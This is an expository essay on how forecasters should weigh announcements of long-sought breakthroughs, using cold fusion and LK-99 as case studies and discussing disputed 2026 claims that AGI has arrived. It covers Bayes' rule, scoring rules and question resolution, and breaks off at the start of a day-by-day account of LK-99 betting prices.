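# False announcements of long-sought breakthroughs: how forecasters should update, and how to settle disputed claims that AGI has arrived

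## What a false breakthrough announcement is and what a forecaster must decide

A false breakthrough announcement is a public statement that a long-awaited result or technology now exists when it does not. Physics has had many, and the best known is probably cold fusion, the 1989 claim that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a laboratory cell. Forecasters, who put probabilities on future events and track their accuracy, have to decide on the day of the announcement how likely the claim is to be true, usually before anyone outside the original team has tested it.

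The LK-99 claim is a good example of a false breakthrough announcement. In late July 2023, a group of South Korean scientists posted two papers online about LK-99, a material that they said conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Known superconductors do this only in extreme cold. Researchers in at least two US national laboratories and three Chinese universities were soon examining the claim (Nellis, *Superconductor claims spark investor frenzy, but scientists are skeptical*, 2023). Three Korean stocks rose almost 30 percent in one day, and shares of American Superconductor rose 60 percent (The Millennial Source, *Is LK-99 a superconductor "breakthrough?"*, 2023). The following Tuesday, a physics centre at the University of Maryland declared that "the game is over". One of the Korean companies lost 29 percent that day, and another, which had denied any connection with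 the discoverers, fell by the 30 percent daily limit (Bloomberg, *Doubts About LK-99 Superconductor Claim Sink Korean Stocks*, 2023). The Korean committee that was supposed to verify the claim was still waiting for a sample.

### Announcement, confirmation and arrival

The announcement, arrival and confirmation of a breakthrough each have their own date. The arrival is the event itself, whether or not anyone has announced or recognised it. Confirmation comes when independent tests have persuaded most informed people that the arrival happened. If all goes well, this is the last of the three dates.

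A breakthrough can arrive well before it is announced, because researchers may check a result in private for months or a company may keep a working system to itself. The time from announcement to confirmation depends on how easily others can test the claim. LK-99 was easy to make from a published recipe, and Chemistry World's *Scramble to replicate supposed room temperature and pressure superconductor* described groups releasing their first attempts within days. A claim that rests on one unusual machine, or on software that only the company can run, is much harder for outsiders to test.

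A false announcement can also precede the real breakthrough by decades. Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves in 1970, but other groups could not reproduce his detections, and physicists first observed the waves directly in 2015. Anyone forecasting the date of a breakthrough has to consider both that an announcement may be false and that the breakthrough may still come later.

After the announcement, the claim is contested until there is a settled verdict, meaning that informed people still disagree about it. It matters a good deal whether they disagree about the facts or about the definition of the thing announced.

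### Three ways a claim can fail

Most people who announce something false believe it. In a typical honest error, the instruments register a real signal that has an ordinary cause. In 2014 the astronomers of the BICEP2 collaboration announced traces of gravitational waves from the early universe in the polarisation of ancient light. The polarisation was real, but interstellar dust had produced it. Superconductor research has had so many errors of this sort that physicists call the materials involved "unidentified superconducting objects", or USOs. "Even good people can be fooled," the physicist Mike Norman of Argonne National Laboratory told Nellis. Repeating the experiment may not expose an honest error, because a second laboratory that follows the same recipe may reproduce the ordinary cause along with the signal.

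Fraud can involve fabrication or falsification, both of which are covered by the research-misconduct rule of the US Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2025). Fabrication is making up data or results, and falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. The rule excludes "honest error or differences of opinion", and a finding of misconduct requires proof, on the balance of the evidence, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Jan Hendrik Schön's papers on organic semiconductors, which appeared in leading journals around 2000, are a standard example of fabrication.

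A forecaster seldom needs to wait for that kind of finding, because whether a material superconducts does not depend on why a paper about it was wrong. But fraud is possible, and someone who invents measurements can make them as clean as they like. Clean data from a single group are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and a new measurement by an independent group counts for more.

In the remaining kind of failure, the thing works as described, but people deny that it deserves the name. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man has gone round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and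 the squirrel were. Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means.

The claims made in 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are largely of this kind. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though no definition is generally accepted. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

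Chalmers adds two qualifications. First, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Two people who agree on everything Astra can do, and differ only on whether to call it AGI, are arguing about a word. Someone who thinks its test results overstate its abilities is arguing about facts, even if all three use the same sentences. Second, some verbal disputes have serious consequences, because laws, contracts and promises depend on what words mean. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recalls that an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft attached a contractual trigger to "AGI". A forecasting question is also a kind of contract, so whoever writes one cannot ignore what the word means.

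Given these failures, a forecaster must decide how likely a new claim is to be true, how to update the forecast of when the breakthrough will arrive if the claim fails, and how to settle a forecasting question when people disagree about whether the breakthrough has already arrived.

### How probable is the claim?

The basic tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by one minus that probability, so a claim with a 20 percent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

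odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a team releases a video of its sample hovering over a magnet. If a team with a real superconductor would produce such a video 90 percent of the time, and a team with some ordinary magnetic material would do so 30 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying odds of 0.25 by 3 gives odds of 0.75, and dividing 0.75 by 1.75 gives a probability of about 43 percent. Evidence that is about as likely either way has a ratio near 1 and should barely change a forecast. A jump in share prices probably has a ratio near 1, since investors can get excited about a false claim almost as easily as about a true one.

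How far a forecaster should believe a reported breakthrough depends heavily on how probable it seemed beforehand. An appendix to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives the example of an experiment whose result, or a stronger one, would occur by chance alone only one time in a hundred. On the appendix's assumptions, the likelihood ratio is about 15, which would raise the probability of a hypothesis from 25 percent to about 83 percent, but from 1 percent to only about 13 percent. In the second case, about seven in eight such findings would be false even though each had passed a fairly strict statistical test. The ratio of 15 is also generous, because the calculation assumes that the true effect, if there is one, is exactly the size observed, which gives the result as much weight as it could have.

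The natural starting point is the base rate, the share of comparable past announcements that proved true. This rate is low in a field with a long history of USOs. The exact rate depends on which announcements count as comparable, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

Attempts to repeat the experiment then supply further likelihood ratios. A failed attempt can be strong evidence against the claim or almost none, depending on its power, which is the probability that it would have succeeded if the claimed effect were real. Suppose the claim stood at 43 percent after the video, and a replication has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed even if the claim is false. If the replication has a power of 80 percent and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.95, or about 0.21, and the claim drops to about 14 percent. If the laboratory rushed the work and the power was only 30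 percent, the same failure lowers the claim only to about 36 percent.

### What should a failure do to the arrival date?

A date forecast is a probability distribution over when something will arrive, rather than a single year, and it includes the probability that the thing never arrives. An invented forecast for room-temperature superconductors might give 20 percent to arrival by the end of 2030, 30 percent to 2031 to 2040, 25 percent to 2041 to 2060, 15 percent to some later date and 10 percent to never.

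The possibility that the event never happens is easy to leave out. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), a paper on scoring such forecasts, begins by assuming that the event will happen at some point and adds the case where it never does as an extension. Forecasting websites can hide this possibility too. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to leave a question's range open if there is even a small chance that the answer lies outside it. On a question about dates, the probability beyond the last year then combines "later" with "never".

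The invented forecast has a median arrival date, the end of 2040, because half of its probability lies before that point. It has no average arrival date, because "never" cannot be averaged with years. The probability of "never" also rises as time passes without an arrival, even if nobody announces or refutes anything. If 2040 ends with no arrival, the first two slices are ruled out, and the 10 points on "never" are 10 of the remaining 50, which doubles its probability to 20 percent.

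A failed announcement is different evidence from the passage of time. The forecaster presumably raised the chance of an early arrival when the claim appeared, and should reverse that increase when the claim collapses. It is harder to decide whether the forecast should end up more pessimistic than it was before the announcement. The failure of one material might be evidence about its whole class of materials, about the difficulty of the problem, or only about that material.

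### How should a disputed question be settled?

The resolution criteria of a forecasting question are the written rules for what counts as yes or no, and the resolver is the person, panel or voting body that applies them. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators resolve questions, and question writers are asked for criteria that leave administrators little discretion. Metaculus also recommends a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Criteria pass if a clairvoyant looking at the future could say definitively whether they had been met.

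Plain-looking sentences often fail this test. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of a cultured animal product for less than $100. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that, as the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to make the terms more precise before settling the bet. "AGI" is much more ambiguous than "restaurant", and *best practices*, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, gives it as an example of a term with too many possible meanings.

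Once the resolver has ruled, the forecasters get their scores. Scoring each of them by the probability they had put on the correct outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes a claim is 80 percent likely to be true would expect to score 0.68 by saying so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.80 by claiming certainty. Under a proper scoring rule, no other answer gives a better expected score than one's real probability. The oldest such rule, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces to Glenn Brier's work in 1950, gives a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Under this rule, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80 percent and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

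The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, which matters for anyone tempted to dismiss an announcement outright. By the figures in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent gains about 0.009 points if it is false and loses 2.3 if it is true.

A forecast of when an event will happen may have to be scored before the event happens. Jonkers and Van Wallendael (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, propose converting it into a forecast of what an observer could have seen by the cut-off, and scoring that. If observation stops in 2035, the years after 2035 and "never" become one outcome, "not yet".

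None of these rules can fix a vague question. In Brier's formula, y is whatever outcome the resolver declares. A forecaster might be 90 percent sure that a system is AGI by their own standard but see only a 40 percent chance that the resolver will agree. Forecasting 40 percent then gives the best expected score.

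## Cold fusion: the 1989 claim and how it was tested

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than any chemical process. Nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so physicists had expected useful amounts of fusion only at temperatures of millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah told a press conference in Salt Lake City that they had achieved fusion at room temperature in a glass jar. The University of Utah said the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology", and Pons told reporters that the cell produced about four and a half times the energy they put in. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), an expert panel's report on the claim for the US Department of Energy,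 includes both statements in its chronology.

Outsiders had few details that day, because the paper did not appear until 10 April. *Fusion in a Flask* (Goodwin, 1989) describes researchers estimating the size of the cell from newspaper photographs. A group at Caltech guessed one of the ingredients wrong, and a team of nearly 40 people at MIT began each day by "reviewing the rumors".

In the late 1920s, two German scientists, Paneth and Peters, had already reported that hydrogen turned into helium when palladium absorbed it at room temperature. They later acknowledged that their helium had come from the air.

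### The cell and the heat

The cell held heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. The positive electrode (the anode) was platinum wire, and the negative one (the cathode) was a piece of palladium, usually a rod. An electric current splits the heavy water, so that oxygen bubbles off at the platinum and deuterium collects at the palladium, which can absorb a great deal of it. In *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, Fleischmann and Pons (1989) argued that compressing deuterium gas to match its compression inside the palladium would take a pressure of more than 10²⁶ atmospheres, and that the crowded nuclei might collide often enough to fuse.

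The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel later estimated the equivalent pressure at only about 15,000 atmospheres. It also pointed out that deuterium nuclei are more than twice as far apart in palladium as in a molecule of deuterium gas, which does not fuse.

Most of the evidence for fusion was heat, which the chemists inferred by calorimetry, the measurement of heat flow. They stood the cell in a large water bath at a fixed temperature. The warmer the cell is than the bath, the faster it loses heat, so they could calibrate the cell with a small heater of known power and then read its heat output from its temperature. Not all the electrical power should turn into heat, because some of it goes into splitting the heavy water and leaves with the gases. That part is about 1.53 volts times the current. For an open cell, which lets the gases escape, the calculation is:

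excess heat = measured heat + (1.53 × current) − electrical power supplied

A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere draws 5 watts. The gases carry off 1.53 watts, so 3.47 watts should appear as heat. If the calorimeter measures 4.47 watts, the excess is 1 watt.

This method can show a false excess if some of the deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the cell, because they then release energy that the formula assumes has left. In the example, complete recombination would produce a false excess of 1.53 watts, or 44 percent of the expected heat. Fleischmann and Pons checked for this by tracking how much heavy water they had to add to keep the cells full, and found the amount they expected if the gases were escaping. But in most of the positive experiments that the panel reviewed, the claimed excess was much smaller than the correction for the gases, so the results depended heavily on the accuracy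 of the calibration and of that correction.

The measurements in the paper were also more modest than the figures in the newspapers. For palladium rods, the excess heat was 5 to 111 percent of the heat expected from the current. Most of the percentages in the hundreds were projections for a cell with a different reaction at the anode, running at 0.5 volts, and an erratum later cut the largest of them from 1,224 percent to 308. The largest excess in watts, 26.8, was calculated for a 10-centimetre rod from a measurement on one 1.25 centimetres long. The two chemists also described a palladium cube that had partly melted and destroyed the cell. They thought this might have been "ignition" but gave no heat measurement for it.

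### The missing neutrons

A calorimeter cannot identify the source of heat, but fusion also produces particles. Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in three known ways. The table uses figures from the Energy Research Advisory Board, with energies in MeV (millions of electronvolts). Its last column assumes that a single reaction produces all the heat.

| Products | Energy per reaction (MeV) | Share of reactions | Reactions per second for 1 watt |
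|---|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 | about half | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 | about half | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 | about 1 in 10 million | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

The first two reactions are about equally common, so they release an average of 3.65 MeV each. One watt is 6.24 × 10¹² MeV per second. Dividing by 3.65 gives about 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second, and about half of them emit a neutron. A cell producing one watt by ordinary deuterium fusion should emit nearly 10¹² neutrons every second, enough to give anyone working beside it a dangerous dose of radiation.

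Fleischmann and Pons reported about 4 × 10⁴ neutrons per second from a rod 0.4 centimetres thick. Their heat table lists 1.75 watts of excess heat for a rod of that size at the same current density. Fusion producing that much heat would release about 1.5 × 10¹² neutrons per second, about 40 million times the number they measured. For their largest heat figure, 26.8 watts, the factor is about 600 million, close to the panel's figure of a billion.

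The two chemists knew about this gap. They wrote that their heat would need between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ reactions per second, and concluded that most of it came from a "hitherto unknown nuclear process". From 10 April at the latest, any reader of the paper could see that the claim was unlikely in two ways. Deuterium had to fuse at room temperature, and the fusion had to produce almost none of the usual neutrons. The panel called these claims separate and equally surprising.

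Even if only the tritium reaction took place, the tritium nuclei would strike the surrounding deuterium and release some 10⁸ neutrons per second for each watt, thousands of times more than the paper reported. Some theorists proposed that nearly all the fusion produced helium-4, and that the energy heated the metal instead of leaving as a gamma ray. Helium should then build up in the palladium. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory looked for it in small palladium wires from Texas A&M University that had supposedly produced about 43 milliwatts for 100 hours. That much energy implies roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ atoms of helium-4. Livermore found none, with a detection limit of 5 × 10⁸ atoms. Fleischmann and Pons had reported helium early on but then retracted the report.

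### Confirmations and retractions, April and May 1989

On 11 April, the day after the paper appeared, a group at Texas A&M announced that it had confirmed the excess heat, which it measured at 20 to 80 percent. Another Texas A&M group and one at Stanford reported excess heat later that month, and researchers in Hungary, India, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union claimed to have found neutrons or other particles.

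Many of these confirmations did not last. The first Texas A&M group had withdrawn its result by 19 June, when members of the panel visited. Laboratories withdrew or toned down most of the neutron claims after finding faults in their counters, some of which responded to humidity or vibration. A group at Frascati in Italy had reported bursts of neutrons from titanium in deuterium gas but could not confirm them later. Voss (1999) recalls in *Whatever happened to cold fusion?* that chemists attempted nuclear physics, physicists attempted electrochemistry, and laboratories announced success before running adequate controls.

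A natural control is to run the same cell with ordinary water, which contains very little deuterium. Without this control, a replication can repeat the original error. The panel's summary table lists no controls for the Utah cells, though the Stanford group and some others used them.

The early count of successes and failures was probably misleading too. A laboratory that sees a signal can announce it the same day, but one that sees nothing has to keep running the experiment long enough to be sure. Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory, ran cells for up to 33 days, and Sandia National Laboratory ran one for 36. A forecaster who counted announcements in mid-April would have counted mostly results that could be announced quickly.

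Some people also took a more modest claim from Brigham Young University as support. The physicist Steven Jones had reported neutrons barely above the natural background and no heat. His rate was about 10¹² times too low to explain measurable heat, so even confirming his result would not have supported the claim of a new power source.

Meanwhile, a group at MIT was examining the most direct evidence for neutrons in the Fleischmann and Pons paper, a peak in the gamma rays from the water bath. Hydrogen in water emits a gamma ray of about 2.2 MeV when it captures a neutron, and the chemists had published the peak as proof that neutrons were present. The MIT group pointed out that the peak was narrower than the type of detector used can produce and that the energy scale was inconsistent. When the group tested a real neutron source, it saw the expected peak along with others from natural background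 radiation, which can be used to check the energy scale.

In the erratum to the paper, Fleischmann and Pons relabelled the vertical axis of the spectrum, so that its top fell from 25,000 counts to 1,000, and changed the recording time from 48 hours to 10. These changes did not make the spectrum more convincing. After further exchanges in the journals, the panel concluded that the supposed detection was an artefact of the apparatus. The heat measurements did not depend on this spectrum, but Fleischmann and Pons had lost their best evidence that the heat was nuclear.

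At the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore, which began on 1 May, Nathan Lewis and colleagues from Caltech reported no excess heat. About a week later, at the Electrochemical Society's meeting in Los Angeles, several speakers said they had confirmed excess heat. A heat "burst" was also first announced there, of 4.2 million joules over two days, or 50 times the electrical energy supplied. After both meetings, Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989) reported that the "nays" outnumbered the "yeas".

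### What the government's panel found

On 24 April, the Secretary of Energy had asked for an assessment. The panel visited six laboratories and finished its report in November. Among research groups with published or forthcoming papers, five had observed excess heat and 13 had not. Among groups that had sent only internal reports or private communications, 11 had seen excess heat or bursts in some cells and 13 had not. A forecaster who knew only that 16 of 42 groups had positive results might have thought the question fairly open.

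The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel had better reasons for doubt than the number of positive and negative reports. Most groups that used closed cells, which recombine the gases and so need no correction for lost energy, found no excess heat. When groups with positive results sent complete cells or materials to other laboratories, the effect usually did not appear. Every positive report that the panel could study in detail had experimental problems, and none of the laboratories it visited could show it a cell said to be producing excess heat at the time.

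The panel also had measurements from Pons's own laboratory. Michael Salamon and colleagues at the University of Utah had monitored several running cells there for 67 hours and found no neutrons above background, with an upper limit of one per second from any cell. That limit is 40,000 times lower than the rate in the original paper. This is strong evidence against steady neutron emission but weaker evidence about the heat, since nobody would expect neutrons from a cell that happened to be producing no heat during those hours.

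The panel found no convincing evidence that the heat came from nuclear reactions or would lead to a useful source of energy. It called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", though Norman Ramsey, the physicist who co-chaired the panel, told Goodwin that this did not mean it was untrue. Ramsey argued for a preamble admitting that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim, because even the strongest proponents agreed that the effect came and went for unknown reasons. The panel recommended against special funding but was open to modest support for careful experiments.

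Some observations remained unexplained, including the bursts, which the panel thought were too large for calibration errors alone to explain. Four outside scientists later reviewed the University of Utah's work and found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. The university's cold fusion institute closed in 1991 after failing to replicate the original results.

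### The loading threshold

Proponents of cold fusion argue that the replications failed because the effect appears only when the palladium holds enough deuterium. This is usually measured by the loading ratio, the number of deuterium atoms per palladium atom. In 1991 Michael McKubre of SRI International suggested that the experiment will always fail unless the ratio exceeds about 0.9. The Caltech cells had reached between 0.77 and 0.80. On this view, Caltech would have seen no heat however many such cells it built, and its result is not evidence about what happens at higher loading.

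Defenders of cold fusion add that loading palladium with deuterium is difficult. It depends on how the manufacturer cast, drew and annealed the metal, and on impurities that nobody controlled for in 1989, when most laboratories bought whatever palladium suppliers had in stock. One defender compares the experiments to sending a hundred anglers out on a lake. If 95 return with nothing and five return with fish, the defender argues, then there are fish in the lake, and the only sensible question is whether the five caught theirs there.

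Proposing a threshold is scientifically legitimate, because many physical effects appear only above or below some critical value. If cold fusion is one of them, many of the failed replications had little power to detect it. Experiments can test for a threshold, but the early evidence for one was poor. The Energy Research Advisory Board found reported deuterium-to-palladium ratios of 0.7 to 1.1 in both positive and negative experiments. These figures are rough, because laboratories usually got them by weighing the cathode and seldom described their precautions against losing deuterium first, so they neither establish a threshold nor rule one out.

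Some proponents also say they see no excess heat below a second threshold, a current of about 100 milliamperes per square centimetre of cathode. But in the original paper, Fleischmann and Pons reported their highest measured percentage of excess heat, 111%, at only 8 milliamperes per square centimetre.

The threshold explains why some cells produce no heat, but the larger problem is that it doesn't explain why the cells that supposedly did produce heat gave off so few neutrons.

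### Later tests

The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) records how 18 reviewers judged the proponents' evidence after 15 more years of work. The proponents told them that fusion occurred at a loading ratio of about 0.95 and that the heat "can be reproduced at will when the proper conditions are reproduced". The reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power, but were much more doubtful that the cause was nuclear. Two-thirds of those who commented did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced.

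Even most of the reviewers who accepted the excess power agreed the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade. This counts against the threshold explanation, since researchers who have found the missing condition should get better results. The proponents also reported helium-4 in five of 16 cells that had produced excess heat, typically at levels very close to background. Some reviewers suspected that this helium came from the air, as Paneth and Peters's had. Peter Hagelstein of MIT, one of the proponents, disputed the count of the reviewers' opinions in Scientific American's *Back to Square One*.

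In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation, which grew to about 30 scientists at several institutions, including MIT, the University of Maryland and the University of British Columbia. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the British Columbia team, explains in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that the group wanted to produce credible new data and keep a low profile, publishing only after thorough internal checks. Its 2019 article in *Nature* reported no evidence for cold fusion. Berlinguette thinks the dismissal in 1989 may still have been premature, because nobody has yet credibly created and thoroughly studied the conditions in which the effect is supposed to occur. The programme was therefore not a final test of the loading threshold, but it does show that a well-funded group with modern equipment and no obvious wish to debunk the claim could not find the effect.

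The US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E, then put about $10 million into eight projects in 2023. The project descriptions in ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* address the main complaint about the 1989 experiments, that few laboratories had looked for heat and fusion products in the same cell. One University of Michigan project combines a calorimeter sensitive to microwatts with neutron and gamma-ray detectors. MIT received the largest grant, $2 million, to look for neutrons and unnatural mixtures of isotopes in metals loaded with hydrogen gas. Two other teams, at Michigan and Texas Tech, provide radiation detection that the rest can use.

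Berlinguette's laboratory had meanwhile turned to a different question, whether electrochemistry could increase a fusion rate that was already measurable. *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*, by Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in August 2025, and some readers took the experiment for a revival of cold fusion. A 30,000-volt supply drives deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already inside. Each ion arrives with about a million times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature. An electrochemical cell on the other side loads the target with extra deuterium. Switching on the cell raised the neutron rate by 15, 11 and 18 percent in three targets, an average of about 15 percent.

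The extra fusion seems well established. The neutrons had the energy expected from deuterium fusion, and filling the cell with ordinary water instead of heavy water cut the neutron rate by 88 percent. But the reactor produced only about 10,500 fusion reactions per second. At 3.65 MeV each, those reactions generated about six billionths of a watt, while the ion beam consumed 15 watts.

Chen and colleagues write in their supplementary notes that the loading "produces a net energy gain", meaning that the ratio of output to input rose slightly, from about 4.1 to 4.5 parts in ten billion. The electrochemical cell consumed a further 0.76 watts and added less than a billionth of a watt of fusion power. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025), Berlinguette says that the team did not achieve a net energy gain.

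None of this vindicates Fleischmann and Pons, who claimed that fusion started by itself in a cell with no beam and produced watts of heat with hardly any neutrons. In the new reactor, the fusion depends on the beam. When the researchers turned off the accelerating voltage, the neutron count fell from about 184 per second to the background level of 0.2, although the palladium was still loaded with deuterium. They did not measure heat. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) points out that physicists have produced fusion by firing deuterium into solid targets since 1934. The new finding is that packing more deuterium into the target produces somewhat more fusion. The experiment does not refute the threshold explanation either, since the loading ratio was only about 0.7.

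A more surprising result came in July 2026 from the University of California, Davis, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose ARPA-E project has similar aims. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that fired much slower deuterium ions into palladium and titanium. Fusion should become extremely rare as the ions slow down, but the rate stopped falling once collision energies dropped below about 2,000 electronvolts. At the lowest energy, 250 electronvolts, it was more than 10¹⁸ times higher than theory predicts for bare nuclei.

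If other groups can reproduce this plateau, physicists will need a better account of how metals affect fusion. The plateau is still far from the 1989 claim. The lowest collision energy was about 10,000 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, and the 1989 panel had calculated that the cold fusion reports of its day needed an enhancement of 40 to 50 powers of ten. Karahadian and colleagues came closest to Fleischmann and Pons's experiment when they ran their electrochemical cell with the beam off, and they detected no protons or neutrons above background.

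## LK-99: the claim, the tests and the forecasts, day by day

Outside laboratories settled the LK-99 claim in about three weeks. The two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) claiming that the material was a superconductor were dated 22 July 2023, and *Nature* reported on 16 August that it was not. Cold fusion had taken most of 1989 to test, and some observations remained unexplained. Thousands of people bet on the LK-99 outcome during the testing, so we can compare their forecasts with the evidence available at the time.

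Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim began studying LK-99 at Korea University in 1999, and its name combines their initials with that year. According to the abstract of the first preprint, copied into a running log called *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, LK-99 superconducts at normal pressure up to at least 127 °C. At the time, no known superconductor worked above about −123 °C at normal pressure, and the record under any conditions was −23 °C, at more than 1.6 million atmospheres.

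### What a superconductor must show

Below its critical temperature, a superconductor has no electrical resistance. It also expels magnetic fields from its interior (the Meissner effect). This is a separate test, because a material with zero resistance alone would not push out a field already inside it when it cooled. Heat capacity also usually jumps when the material becomes superconducting.

A material that does not superconduct can easily show signs of these properties. To measure a small resistance, physicists usually pass a current between two outer wires and read the voltage between two inner ones. If an inner contact is faulty, the measured voltage can drop to nearly zero even though the sample still has resistance. A crude meter will also read about zero for an ordinary metal. Copper has a resistivity of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ ohm-centimetres, and the main betting question on LK-99 required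 roughly 10⁻¹¹, about 170,000 times lower.

Levitation doesn't prove superconductivity either. Many ordinary materials are diamagnetic, meaning that magnets weakly repel them, and a piece of graphite can float above a strong magnet. A ferromagnetic flake, which magnets attract as they do iron, can stand on one edge and appear to half float. An impure superconductor would normally also lock in place relative to the magnet. In the Korean team's video, one corner of the sample always touched the magnet, and the sample didn't lock in place.

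The team claimed in the abstract to have proved zero resistance and the Meissner effect, but the data were much weaker than that claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and probability, asked for expert help with the data in *My current LK99 questions*, and several physicists replied. One pointed out that the team had treated a noisy stretch of the resistance graph in its second preprint as zero. The same curve appears in a paper the team had published in Korean in April, but 0.02 ohm-centimetres lower, a difference of more than 10,000 times the resistivity of copper.

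Other parts of the data were harder to dismiss. In one graph, the voltage stayed near zero until the current reached a critical value, and that value fell as the temperature rose, as in a superconductor. Danielle Fong, an energy entrepreneur, argued on 30 July that nobody gets such a graph by accident, so the team had either found something or faked it. The physicists thought that heating at the contacts might produce similar jumps in voltage. One of them also noticed that, unless there was a calibration error, the magnetic measurements on one sample meant that at least a fifth of it was superconducting.

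A reader of the preprints therefore had some reason to take the claim seriously, but many more ways to explain it without superconductivity.

### Five questions about one material

Three betting sites ran large markets. Manifold uses play money, Polymarket uses a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and Kalshi takes ordinary dollars under US regulation. A contract on these sites pays out if the event happens, so its price can be read as a probability. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, without betting.

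No two of the forecasting questions were the same, though all of them seemed to be about whether LK-99 was real. The table draws on the rules in Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), the copy of Polymarket's wording in Scrapbox's *Polymarket*, and the extracts from Kalshi's rules in Manifold's *Room-temp superconductor reported in major journal by end of 2024?*. The two Metaculus questions are *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) and *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023).

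| Site | What had to happen for "yes" | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Someone convincingly demonstrates superconductivity in LK-99; a preprint is enough | End of 2024 |
| Polymarket | Independent researchers replicate the first preprint's results at least twice | End of 2023 |
| Kalshi | A peer-reviewed journal reports a room-temperature superconductor of any kind, at any pressure | End of 2024 |
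| Metaculus, first question | The first independent attempt confirms the discovery | July 2024 |
| Metaculus, second question | Any peer-reviewed attempt confirms the discovery | End of 2024 |

Because of these differences, the same beliefs can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave LK-99 a 30 percent chance of being real and thought the first laboratory to report had a one in three chance of making a good enough sample. The forecaster should say 10 percent on the first Metaculus question and perhaps close to 30 percent on Manifold. On 31 July, Scott Alexander reported in his Astral Codex Ten post *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that two very large markets were within one percentage point of each other, while Metaculus was much lower, probably because its question covered only the first attempt.

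Kalshi's question differed most from the others. A new material squeezed between diamonds could have settled it as "yes" even if LK-99 was not a superconductor. It could also have settled as "no" if LK-99 was a superconductor but the result was not published in a journal by the deadline. A Kalshi price of 45 percent therefore did not mean a 45 percent chance that the Korean researchers were right.

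Polymarket's question had a different weakness, because "results" could mean either the odd measurements or the superconductivity. The Manifold question's creator removed that ambiguity on 27 July by saying that another group getting the "same kinda sus data" would not count.

### 25 July to 1 August: prices rise

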